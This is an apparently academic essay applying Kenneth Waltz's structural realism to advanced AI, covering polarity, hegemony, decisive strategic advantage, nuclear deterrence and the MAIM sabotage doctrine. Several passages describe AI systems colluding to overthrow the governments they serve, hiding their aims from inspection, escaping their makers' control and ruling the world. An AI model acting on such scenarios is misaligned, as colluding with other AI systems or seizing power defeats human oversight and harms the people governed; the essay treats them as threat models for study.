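Whether an actor is free from command depends more on fact than on law. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, yet it decides how to meet its own defence needs. The Islamic State group taxed people, ran courts and fought from the Iraqi city of Mosul between 2014 and 2017 without recognition from anyone. Legal personhood is not enough either, since companies have it and still obey governments. An AI system with a bank account and the right to sue would be no closer to being a unit if a judge could order its owner to switch it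 off.

Today's AI systems clearly fail this last test because they run on the hardware of companies that answer to states. Waltz's condition applies to AI systems as much as to companies, so a system that passed all four tests would still be a minor actor, like the Islamic State group, unless it could rival the great powers.

Cotra describes a way AI systems could gain power without slowly accumulating resources. Every military may eventually have to rely on AI to defend it against everyone else's AI. If the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces both had aims that their governments did not share, they might cooperate to remove both governments from power, even if their aims also differed from each other's. They would then control two great powers, including their territory, industry and nuclear weapons.

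It is hard to say how likely this is, since it requires two failures of control at once and a successful conspiracy between rivals. If each system went on running one country, the international structure would still consist of two great powers with nobody above them. Waltz would expect the conspirators to become wary of each other as soon as they had won.

### New units and a new ordering principle

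He and his colleagues put changes in the nature of the units in the same category as changes in the organising principles of world politics. Their historical example is the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which they credit with replacing a medieval order of religious hierarchy and imperial overlordship with sovereign states. Historians may find it natural to group the two kinds of change, since new kinds of actor and new rules often arrive together.

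Waltz's definition requires us to separate a new kind of member from a new ordering principle. He thought that anarchy works in much the same way among tribes, nations or street gangs, so changing the kind of member does not end it. Anarchy ends when someone gains the right to command the others. If a company or an AI system joined the great powers, the ordering principle would stay the same as long as every member still had to look after itself. Waltz expected people to rename international politics after a real transformation, and they might be tempted to do so in this case even though the system was still anarchic.

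On Waltz's scale, a company or AI system that joined the existing great powers would change the system's polarity, because their number would rise by one. If it took over or replaced one of them, the number would stay the same and the change would be at the unit level. There could be a transformation only if it gained the right to command the others, as one AI system ruling the whole world would. It seems odd to record the first non-human great power as an increase from two to three, or as no change in structure. Waltz could reply that he was measuring how the members stand in relation to one another, and that explaining what the members are takes a separate theory.

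That reply would be more convincing if the new members were enough like the old ones. The first difficulty is functional differentiation, because an AI system might have no population to govern and might only protect its machines and pursue some aim of its own. Competition might push it to copy states by seizing land for power stations and ruling the people who lived there. But it might manage without doing this, and the great powers would then differ in function under anarchy, which Waltz did not expect.

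AI systems would also be hard to count. A state occupies one territory and seldom merges with another state, but an AI system could run as thousands of copies, some of them in a rival's territory, and might merge with another system within hours. Whether the copies counted as one great power or many would depend on whether they kept the same aims and acted together, which could change faster than outsiders could detect.

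The inference from anarchy to self-help might also weaken, because it depends on uncertainty about others' intentions. Two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor that both had reason to trust. If these methods worked, the systems could disarm towards each other with no authority above them. If either system could hide its real aims from inspection, each would watch the other and assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

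## Distribution of capabilities: when an AI lead changes the number of great powers

Great powers would be hard to count if some of them were AI systems that could copy themselves or merge. States are easier to count, but even for states Waltz never said exactly how to do it.

Waltz treated the distribution of capabilities as a property of the system because a country's rank can change while the country itself stays the same. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, for example, the United States gained no territory, soldiers or factories, but it became the only great power.

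Alliances do not count as great powers, and for a similar reason neither did the European Union. In 2000 Waltz thought that the EU had the population, resources, technology and armed forces of a great power, but it needed its members' consent on foreign and military policy, so it could do nothing bold. He added that if Britain and France merged their nuclear forces as the core of a European military organisation, other countries would begin to treat Europe as a major force.

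### Waltz's list of capabilities

In 1979 Waltz wrote that a state's rank depends on the size of its population and territory, resource endowment, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. He insisted on ranking states by all of these together, because a state that has to look after itself draws on everything it has. Excelling in one respect therefore does not put a state in the top rank. Canada, for example, has more territory than China but is not considered a great power.

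Waltz used Japan as his example of a country with most of the capabilities on his list. He argued that such a country is vulnerable to others that have what it lacks, and Japan above all lacked nuclear weapons. He called a decision not to become a great power a structural anomaly and expected Japan to reverse its decision, probably soon. Japan has kept to it for much longer than he expected.

Waltz offered no formula for combining the items and no threshold for the top rank. He admitted that states have different mixes of capabilities, which are hard to compare, and that the importance of each item changes over time. But he thought common sense could settle the matter, much as it tells people how many major firms there are in an industry dominated by a few. He observed that people generally agree on who the great powers of a period were, with a few marginal exceptions. His list of past great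 powers does little to explain how they reach that agreement. He adapted it from a table in Quincy Wright's *A Study of War*, which records the states that fought in "general wars" from 1600 to 1941 but gives no criteria for calling a war general.

Waltz's own common-sense judgment of Russia's status changed. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), he wrote that bipolarity had survived the Soviet collapse in an altered state, because Russia still took care of itself and no new great power had emerged. By 2000 he was writing that the system had become unipolar as soon as the Soviet Union fell.

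### How many great powers there are now

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has tried to identify great powers by measurement rather than common sense. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) started with the states that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990. She compared their economies and armed forces with those of the leading state of their day, then used the results to set thresholds for great-power status. Many great powers were far weaker than the leader, with only a quarter or a third of its gross domestic product (GDP). The Soviet Union absorbed most of America's military and diplomatic effort for decades, yet its economy at its peak was only about 44 per cent as large as America's.

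By these thresholds there are now two great powers, the United States and China. Lind finds that China is stronger on most measures than the Soviet Union ever was. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but too little military power. India and Russia are close to the economic thresholds but spend far too little on their armed forces.

Other scholars count the great powers differently, as Toft explains in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (2025). John Mearsheimer and others who look mainly at military capabilities include Russia, so they consider the world multipolar. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth think that a second great power would have to be roughly level with the first, so they consider the world still unipolar. Toft agrees with Lind and dates the return of bipolarity to the late 2010s. These scholars disagree more about how strong a state must be to count as a great power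 than about how strong China is.

The choice of measure makes a large difference too. Toft reports that China's GDP is 133 per cent of America's when adjusted for local prices, but 42 per cent when also adjusted for income per head. The second adjustment is made because a poorer population consumes more of what it produces, which leaves less for the state to use. On that measure Russia's economy is 9 per cent of America's, and its military budget is about the same proportion of America's. Toft also points out that Russia has struggled to defeat Ukraine, whose economy and military spending before the war were about a tenth of Russia's. The comparison is a little unfair to Russia, because Western countries have given Ukraine some 250 billion euros in aid.

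Toft concedes that thresholds for technological prowess and political competence are hard to set with Lind's method, so an AI lead would show up only after it had raised a country's output or changed its armed forces. If AI made weapons much cheaper, a country could also strengthen its forces while spending less on them, and a measure based on military budgets would wrongly show a decline.

### How AI would enter the list

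Sajduk (2019) uses Waltz's terms in *Theoretical premises of the impact of artificial intelligence on the international relations*, writing that AI can alter the capabilities of states and thereby the balance of power. AI could affect nearly every capability Waltz lists.

Advanced AI would probably affect economic capability most, because a shortage of skilled people now limits much of what an economy can do. If AI did their work, population would count for less. A country of ten million with enough chips and electricity might do as much research as a country of a hundred million. Resources might count for more, since data centres need a lot of electricity. The armed forces would gain directly from better weapons and intelligence, and indirectly from a richer economy to pay for them. The effect on political competence is harder to guess, because AI that helps officials plan could also flood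 a country with false reports or put many voters out of work.

AI could change the ranking of states in two ways. It could give a state more of some capability, or it could change how much existing capabilities are worth. For example, if AI made a large population less valuable, a populous country might fall in the ranking even if its population stayed the same.

A lead in models or chips is far from enough to change polarity. It counts for little on Waltz's list until it raises output or strengthens the armed forces, which takes factories, power stations, trained soldiers and time. According to figures Segal reports, the United States had five times China's share of the world's AI computing power in May 2025. If computing power alone decided rank, China would have been a doubtful great power at best, but Lind and Toft put it in the top rank because of its economy and armed forces.

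The lagging country may also not need to catch up. One contributor to *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a debate about American dominance, argues that a country needs only a sufficient quantity of "good enough" technology to influence major international decisions. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and is now a major chip producer, so America's technological lead might not be decisive in a war. This argument works best for technologies whose second-best version works nearly as well, as a slightly less accurate missile does against a city. It would work less well for AI if the better system could find and disable the weaker one, or if each generation of AI helped its owner build the next.

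### A network study of AI and the international system

Granados and De la Peña (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and International System Structure*, tried to measure how AI affects the structure of the international system. They built a network of countries linked by their dealings with one another. It has four layers, which use exports to represent economic power, foreign direct investment for financial power, diplomatic posts for diplomatic power, and arms exports for military power. The combined network for 2018 has 213 countries and 11,509 links. They also weighted each country by its GDP, currency reserves, contribution to the United Nations budget and military spending, then added indicators of technology and AI, including patents, research papers, experts, companies and start-ups.

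In the model, a country attracts links for two reasons. The links it already has draw in more, and it can also compete for new ones through its own ability, called "international fitness" in the study. Luxembourg, for example, has fewer people than many cities, but its advanced financial markets put it near the centre of the financial layer.

In the trade layer, the United States and China are each a hub, with countries such as Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom between them. The main change since 2000 is that China moved towards the centre. Adding AI changed the shape of the combined network only slightly, making some countries more central and others less so. Granados and De la Peña also mapped who wrote papers together for a leading AI conference. In 2000, American institutions produced 66 per cent of the papers. By 2019, the United States and China were the two hubs, and the link between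 them was the strongest in the network. Most poorer countries hardly took part, although India and Brazil did better. Granados and De la Peña expect AI to widen the gap between the centre and the periphery unless countries that are behind invest heavily in science and education.

"Structure" in this study means the pattern of ties between countries. Waltz classed trade, investment and diplomacy as process, so most of what the network shows falls outside his definition. The weights for GDP and military spending come closer to it, but the study sets no threshold for a great power. Two hubs may suggest bipolarity, but a well-connected place is not necessarily a strong one, as Luxembourg shows. The data also stop in 2019, before today's leading AI systems existed, and a count of papers is weak evidence of who can build the best models in 2026. The widening gap is the study's most relevant finding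 on polarity, because if it continues, AI is unlikely to produce many new great powers.

### An invented example

Suppose there are two great powers, A and B, and an index that combines everything on Waltz's list. Waltz gave no way to construct such an index, so it and all the numbers here are invented. A starts at 100 and B at 90. AI then makes A's score grow by 30 per cent a year, while the score of B, which cannot match A's AI, grows by 5 per cent. After *t* years, A's score is 100 × 1.30^*t* and B's is 90 × 1.05^*t*. The ratio of A's score to B's is about 1.11 × 1.238^*t*, which doubles roughly every three and a quarter years.

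| Year | A | B | A divided by B | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 1.1 | 90% |
| 3 | 220 | 104 | 2.1 | 47% |
| 5 | 371 | 115 | 3.2 | 31% |
| 6 | 483 | 121 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,379 | 147 | 9.4 | 11% |

People who agreed on every number in the table could still disagree by four years or more about when bipolarity ended. Anyone who requires near parity would say it ended within the first two years, since by then B has fallen to 59 per cent of A. B drops below the Soviet Union's peak share, 44 per cent, during the fourth year. At the end of the sixth, it reaches a quarter of A's strength, the lower of the two fractions that Lind gives as common among past great powers. Her fractions are for GDP, and she tests military power separately, so they are only a rough guide to an index like this one. By year ten, with B at 11 per cent, few people would still count two great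 powers.

B grows steadily in this example and is 63 per cent stronger after ten years. It loses its rank only because of what happens in A.

B's lead over the weaker states also matters. Lind cites Hans Morgenthau, an earlier realist, who called the United States and the Soviet Union superpowers partly because both were so far ahead of the next in rank. If every other state stood at 20 or less in year ten, B would be at least seven times as strong as any of them and a ninth as strong as A. Waltz counts great powers in whole numbers, and such a count can't describe this distribution well.

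Anarchy remains throughout. In year ten, as at the start, nobody has a right to command B, and B raises its own army and chooses its own allies. If B has nuclear forces that would survive an attack, then on Waltz's account of deterrence, a ratio of 9.4 may be less of a threat to its survival than the number implies. A ratio of general strength cannot be used to determine whether a lead could ever be large enough to end other states' independence.

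The example assumes extreme growth rates. In 2000 Waltz thought that China could sustain growth of 7 to 9 per cent for another decade or more, which doubles an economy in eight to ten years, whereas A's strength doubles in less than three. The example also assumes that B never acquires the technology. If B obtained equally good AI after three years and then grew at 30 per cent, it would stay at 47 per cent of A's strength, slightly above the Soviet peak. If it took six years, it would stay at a quarter. The result therefore depends as much on how long A can keep its AI to itself as on how fast A grows.

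### Whether a single great power would last

Waltz considered unipolarity the least durable arrangement for two reasons. The first is that dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks beyond their borders. He cited Ted Robert Gurr's study of 336 political systems, which concluded that empires decay mainly because concentrated power leads to its own misuse. The second is that even if a dominant power behaves with restraint, weaker states worry about what it will do later. Some build up their own strength and others look for allies, until power is in balance again.

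Waltz had to explain why a new balance was not forming faster. He argued that enough great powers had remained after earlier great wars to form a new balance easily, whereas only one remained after the Cold War. He could predict from his theory that a balance would return, but not when. He also allowed that a dominant power may suppress balancing, as he thought the United States had done in Europe, and that weak or divided neighbours may never manage to combine, as had long been true in the Western Hemisphere.

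Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, took the opposite view, that unipolarity is durable and peaceful. He argued that the American lead was so large, and extended to so many kinds of power, that no state or likely coalition could match it. Lind adds a further step in his argument, that because such dominance is easy to see, potential challengers are unlikely to start a war by miscalculation. Geography also helped. Past coalitions formed against states in the middle of a continent, such as France and Germany, whose armies could march into their neighbours. Oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, so a rising challenger would frighten its own neighbours first. Wohlforth thought the main threat to unipolarity was that the United States might fail to stay involved abroad.

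However, durability and peace are separate claims. A unipolar system could last a century while the dominant state fought one small country after another. Nuno Monteiro notes in *Unrest Assured* that Wohlforth's "stability" requires both durability and peace, the two senses Ruggie found in Waltz's use of the word.

Events since then have not settled the argument. If Lind and Toft are right about China, unipolarity lasted less than thirty years, which favours Waltz. But Waltz expected a multipolar world, and in 2000 he thought Japan was closer to the top rank than China was. China also grew rich partly by trading with the United States, so its rise is weak evidence that fear of a dominant power drives other states to balance against it. China's military build-up fits Waltz's account better. Brooks and Wohlforth deny that unipolarity has ended. Waltz's prediction is also hard to refute because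 he set no date for it.

An AI lead would strengthen parts of both arguments. A country growing at 30 per cent a year could pay for commitments that would have exhausted earlier empires, which would weaken Waltz's first reason. His second reason would become stronger, because other governments would see the gap widen every year and have reason to act early. But Wohlforth's point about the size of the lead would soon apply. In year ten of the invented example, five states as strong as B would together have little more than half of A's strength, even if they could act as one. They would do better to copy A's technology than to rely on an alliance, and they would have to copy it in the first few years.

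The leader's location would also matter. By Wohlforth's reasoning, an AI lead in China would alarm Japan, India and Russia sooner than an equal lead in the United States. AI might weaken the effect of distance, since an attack on computer networks can cross an ocean as easily as a land border.

### Which outcomes would change the number

AI could add a great power by helping a country meet the part of the threshold it has so far missed. Toft notes that Germany and Japan would cross the threshold if they mobilised their military potential. Both have ageing populations, and autonomous weapons would let them build larger forces with fewer young people. If one of them crossed it, the world would go from two great powers to three, changing its polarity. The new power would need to control its own AI, because forces that depended on rented American models might add more to America's strength than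 to Japan's or Germany's.

A great power could also drop out, as B does, and its rival need not be the cause. The Soviet Union broke up from within, and Lind forecasts that China will remain a great power if it avoids domestic political upheaval. If AI put tens of millions of people out of work in a great power whose government could not cope, the country might lose that status through a failure of political stability and competence, the last item on Waltz's list. That would also be a change of polarity, from bipolarity to unipolarity.

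Toft counts four changes of polarity since 1900: one after each world war, one at the end of the Cold War, and one now under way. He expects each to disrupt old rivalries, rearrange alliances, create and destroy states, and bring down governments, with the effects unfolding over roughly a decade. In the invented example, the shift takes about six years, so other governments would still be adjusting to its early part when B fell out of the top rank.

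If AI widened the gap between the United States and China but left both above the great-power threshold, polarity would stay the same, so this would count as a unit-level change on the scale used here. That label is awkward because the distribution of capabilities would still have shifted. Donnelly objects that Waltz's approach is like describing the distribution of wealth by counting billionaires, and this objection is strongest here. China would probably behave differently at 45 per cent of American strength than at 90 per cent, and the number of great powers cannot explain that difference because it is two in both cases.

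AI might instead spread quickly to many states. If A and B both grew at 30 per cent a year, each would be nearly fourteen times as strong after ten years, but the ratio between them would still be 1.1. Rapid spread changes the number of great powers only if it helps weaker states more than stronger ones. *AI World Order* (2025) argues that AI centralises and decentralises power at the same time. Models that anyone can download help countries that could never have trained their own, but running them on a national scale takes chips and electricity, which the richest states can most easily buy.

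## One state with a decisive AI advantage: unipolarity, hegemony or world rule

In year ten of the invented example, country A was more than nine times as strong as B and was the only great power left, but B could still refuse its orders. Some writers on AI think a real country leading in AI could gain a much greater advantage, until no other country could refuse it anything.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a military version of the idea, in which the advantage comes from superintelligence, or AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper sets two conditions for such an advantage: the leader's military power would have to grow too quickly for other states to match it or interfere in time, and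 the new capabilities would have to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones.

Such a lead might produce what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart.

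Knowing that a state has a decisive strategic advantage, or that the world is a singleton, is not enough to tell whether the structure has changed. A decisive strategic advantage is an ability. A government might hold it for six months, decide not to use it, and lose it when others caught up, with every state remaining independent throughout. A singleton can also exist without anyone commanding anyone else. Bostrom allows that one could form because all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or because a moral code spread that required its followers to favour one another. Waltz would call that an anarchy of like-minded states, just as he thought a world of democracies would still be anarchic. Conversely, a government over the whole Earth would place the states under it in a hierarchy, but by Bostrom's definition it would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were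 within reach.

### The steps from a lead to world rule

Polarity changes when the leading state's last equal stops being a great power, leaving the leader as the only one. Other states continue to arm themselves and choose their allies, as they did after the Soviet Union broke up.

Under hegemony, the leader also dominates other states, which remain formally independent and keep their own forces. It might dictate who could buy advanced chips or how large a model a foreign laboratory could train, and other governments would comply because refusing would do them more harm. Finland lived beside the Soviet Union on roughly these terms. It declined Marshall Plan aid in 1947 to avoid offending Moscow and stayed out of NATO for the whole Cold War, but it elected its own governments and kept its own army. Lake would see some hierarchy in such a relationship if the weaker state came to accept the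 stronger one's decisions as binding. For Waltz, hegemony in an already unipolar world does not change the structure further, since there is still one great power and no state has gained a right to command.

The next step is to disarm everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries in most respects but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, so it would probably get no further than hegemony. A strategic monopoly would upset the nuclear balance itself and leave rivals at the leader's mercy, so the leader could disarm them.

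Disarmament alone would not necessarily end anarchy. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines or an air force, but Germany still governed itself, and it rearmed openly from 1935 when nobody enforced the limits. If the leading state permanently inspected every country and stopped any government that attacked a neighbour, it would be doing for states what Waltz thought a government does for its citizens. Belgium would then have about as little need for its own army as Oregon has. The ordering principle would have changed, even if the leading state left other countries to run their own taxes and schools.

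Under direct command, the leader also tells governments what to do at home. The American occupation authorities did this in Japan between 1945 and 1952, when they gave orders to Japanese ministries, abolished the armed forces and drafted a new constitution. That was hierarchy, but it did not transform the international system, because the Soviet Union and most other countries remained outside it. Transforming the system would require command over all the major powers.

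| Step | What other states keep | Smaller historical case | Grade of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolarity | Their forces and their policies | The world after 1991 | Change of polarity |
| Hegemony | Their forces and some of their policies | Finland in the Cold War | Unit-level change, if the world is already unipolar |
| Disarmament | Self-government without defence | Germany after 1919 | Unit-level change if the leader goes home, transformation if it polices everyone for good |
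| Direct command | Local administration | Japan, 1945–1952 | Transformation, if it covers all the major powers |

A leading state could skip steps by disarming the only other great power in a surprise attack, which would immediately make the system unipolar.

### Whether rule by force is hierarchy

Suppose a leader commands every government in the world, and every government obeys only out of fear. One could argue that the world is still an anarchy, though a very lopsided one, because Waltz defined hierarchy by a right to command, and fear doesn't give the leader that right. Lake also rules out coercion as a basis for authority. Waltz wrote in 1979 that any authority that emerges among states soon reduces to "a particular expression of capability", which seems to imply that the world ruler would have only great strength.

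But Waltz was describing a world without agents whose authority extended across the system, and he said that formal relations of command do not develop among states because there are no such agents. A ruler with inspectors, judges and police in every country would have them. Waltz's standard for a legitimate government is also very low, since a government can meet it even if nobody likes the public agents who control the use of force. Stalin's Soviet Union met that standard, and a hated world empire could too.

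A state can win a war without gaining control over the use of force. American-led forces overthrew Saddam Hussein's government in about three weeks in 2003, and their occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army by decree. But militias and insurgents kept fighting, and many Iraqis armed themselves because nobody else would protect them. Although the occupiers could win almost any battle, self-help returned within a single country. A state that tried to lead the world through threats from a distance would have a similar problem. It could extort a great deal by threatening to destroy any capital, but without agents on the ground it could not stop governments from secretly arming against one another.

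Rule by force should therefore count as hierarchy once the ruler's agents routinely decide, everywhere, who may use force. Waltz kept only two ordering principles, anarchy and hierarchy, because we should expect states to behave differently under each. Behavior would differ from anarchy under such a ruler, since a governor who raised an army would be a rebel and a war between two countries would be a civil war.

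A drawback of this reading is that it makes the first and third parts of Waltz's definition less distinct than he suggests. If a right to command comes down to an organised ability to command, a sufficiently extreme distribution of capabilities seems to produce hierarchy by itself. The two parts can still be told apart, because a state may have overwhelming strength without setting up institutions to rule others. The United States of the 1990s had far more power than any other state, but it did not govern Brazil or India.

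AI could make it easier than ever to rule without consent. Around 1900, roughly a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service, most of them British, administered some 300 million people. They could do this only because Indian clerks, policemen and soldiers did nearly all the work, and British rule became untenable as that cooperation failed. A government whose AI systems watched the population and directed armed machines would not need such cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance might sustain a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge.

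### Rule by an AI system

The same test applies if the ruler is an AI system. Waltz left the character of the units out of his definition, so it doesn't matter whether the ruler has a body or was elected. If the AI's agents decided who could use force and governments had to obey them, the world would have passed from anarchy to hierarchy.

Bostrom describes a stranger possibility, in which a superintelligent machine enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is almost undetectable in daily life. If, for example, every missile fired at another country failed shortly after launch and nobody knew why, the machine would have final control over the use of force, but no government would have received an order from it. Governments would keep buying missiles because they would not know they were safe from attack. Bostrom would call this a singleton from the start. On Waltz's definition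 it would be an anarchy, because nobody can have a duty to obey commands that nobody issues. States would behave as Waltz expected for a while, but once they understood what was happening, they would have little reason to keep arming against one another.

An AI ruler might also split. If the copies that ran different continents developed separate aims, and each controlled its own forces, there would again be several powers with nobody above them. Bostrom's singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, but only if some agency can still make the final decisions.

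A government that tried to rule the world through superintelligence might not end up as the ruler. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overpower foreign armies would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it would gain so much power at home that democratic checks would probably not survive. In Waltz's terms, a world ruled by the President of the United States, by a handful of officials or by the AI system itself would be a hierarchy in each case, though life would differ for the people living in it.

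### How a lead might become decisive

The case for a decisive advantage depends mainly on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times, which in theory would match the working time of a million researchers. Their argument holds with a much smaller gain, because a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

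At that pace, a lead of six months would be worth five years of progress at the old rate. But the calendar gap might stay the same, because a rival that started its own recursion six months later and went equally fast would reach each new system six months after the leader. The leader would have to use that interval to keep the rival from following. Bostrom thinks it could, by using its superior technology to stop others catching up in the areas that matter most to its security.

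Experts disagree about when AI might become capable of this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, Miles Brundage forecast that by 2027 AI would be capable of most economically valuable work done on a computer. Karl Mueller, who defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as including the ability to improve itself, did not expect it before the 2030s. He also assumed that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it.

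Evidence from late 2026 favours the faster forecast. AI agents already do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so a forecast of self-improving AI in the 2030s now looks late. Mueller's assumption of slow adoption may prove more accurate, since we can infer little from progress in AI research about how quickly an army can change its equipment.

AI could also make the leading state richer. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend increasingly on the capability of its AI systems and the number of chips it has to run them, since AI turns capital into labour. Such economic growth would make the international system unipolar and probably make the leading state a hegemon. But to disarm a nuclear rival, that state would also have to avoid retaliation.

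Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways in which AI might make that possible. It could analyse sensor data well enough to locate submarines, find mobile missile launchers on land, deceive an enemy, or guide a missile shield that stopped whatever survived a first strike. They compare the only country with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That comparison overstates the role of technology. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with the help of tens of thousands of indigenous allies, after smallpox had killed a large part of its population. The Aztecs also had no way to strike back at Spanish cities.

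### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks even a superintelligent AI is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. To escape it, the state leading in AI would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy completely or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines at sea, launchers on the roads, bombers in the air and weapons in buried stores, all at about the same time. Suppose the enemy has 200 separately based weapons, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each. The probability of destroying all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance against each, it rises to about 82 per cent. Fearon adds that no government could have much confidence in figures like these, because nobody can rehearse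 the whole operation against a real enemy. The defender can also add decoys, and Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that finding the real weapons among them may be beyond any computer, however good.

The chances would not be independent if one cyberattack could disable the command system behind all 200 weapons. This is probably the more worrying route. Fearon proposes cutting those systems off from outside networks much more thoroughly, and protecting any signals that must be sent by radio with strong encryption and paper tables of random codes. He also thinks the effects would be temporary, so the attacker would quickly have to launch physical strikes or overthrow the government.

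Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a bomb does not have to arrive by missile. If smugglers can bring huge quantities of drugs into a country, a frightened nuclear state could bring in a small bomb. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that if submarines did become easy to detect in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

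North Korea shows that a larger economy gives a state little advantage against a nuclear-armed opponent. Its population is 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, but the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by running risks. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome, and few things matter more to a government than its own survival. So B, with a ninth of A's strength, might have to accept A's trade rules, but it could credibly refuse to give up its weapons.

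Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's generals and leaders. His countermeasures would also take time, so a sudden breakthrough made in secret would be more dangerous than a gradual one. Some of the countermeasures are themselves alarming. If nuclear states hid bombs in one another's cities, they would preserve deterrence, but an accident or a rogue officer could destroy a city without warning.

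The argument applies only to states with secure arsenals. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and not all of those weapons would survive a well-planned attack. The leading state might disarm or command many of the states without secure arsenals, even if it could not do the same to China and Russia. The system would still be anarchic, because its major members would still answer to nobody, but most of the world's governments might be subject to something like an empire.

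Slow deployment is a further obstacle. Fearon points out that even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm has to be funded and manufactured, and troops have to be trained to use it, with people disagreeing at each stage. He suspects that the greatest military advantage will go to the country that reorganises its defence industry best. AI-run factories could shorten the delay, but someone would still have to build them, and rivals would see the construction.

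Waltz treated nuclear weapons as a unit-level change, and by the same reasoning an AI capability that took away their protection would be one too. It could still make a transformation possible, because that protection is the main thing that now lets a weaker state refuse a stronger one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might act before they know whether their arsenals would survive. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, argue that states will disable a rival's AI project before it can produce a strategic monopoly. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

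Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state races towards superintelligence, other countries are in danger if it loses control of the technology and at its mercy if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they have the means. Spies can learn where the project is vulnerable, insiders can tamper with training data, and hackers can quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. If that fails, rivals can attack power stations and cooling systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres.

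A government could try to protect its project by building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. They conclude that any state seeking a monopoly must expect sabotage, and that this is already the situation between the AI superpowers. They recommend that governments make the stand-off safer by stating which acts they would respond to and how. They also recommend putting data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that rivals do not bomb data centres that only run chatbots.

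The analogy with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before the dangerous system exists, on its own guess about when a research project has gone too far. A company that sells a chatbot may use the same chips to train its successor, and a rival could find it hard to tell ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend hidden attacks because a failed training run can look like bad luck, but sabotage that nobody recognises does little to discourage the next project.

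Mueller considers how a state might deter attacks on its own AI projects. It could harden its facilities or threaten to retaliate, and he thinks American and Chinese nuclear and conventional forces already do much to discourage large-scale strikes. If those threats work, rivals are deterred from missile strikes, the top of the MAIM escalation ladder, and are left with limited or deniable attacks. These can slow a project but may not stop it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

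China might also choose not to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal the results and then put them to better use. That strategy makes sense only if China could survive coming second, so a government that expected the winner to gain a strategic monopoly could not risk it.

### The self-defeating race

Katzke and Futerman dispute the claim that the United States must build superintelligence first because otherwise China will build it and dominate the United States. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival, but they argue that these same assumptions make racing a serious mistake.

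If the advantage is decisive, China and Russia must regard an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have to strike before it succeeded, because afterwards they could no longer deter the United States. They might calculate that a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres and chip factories would carry some risk of nuclear war but be less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not know what superintelligence could do, failed to notice the project, or believed that they could win the race themselves. But rivals that knew enough to race would know what superintelligence could do, and a project of that size would be very hard to hide. If rivals thought they could win, the United States could not be confident of winning.

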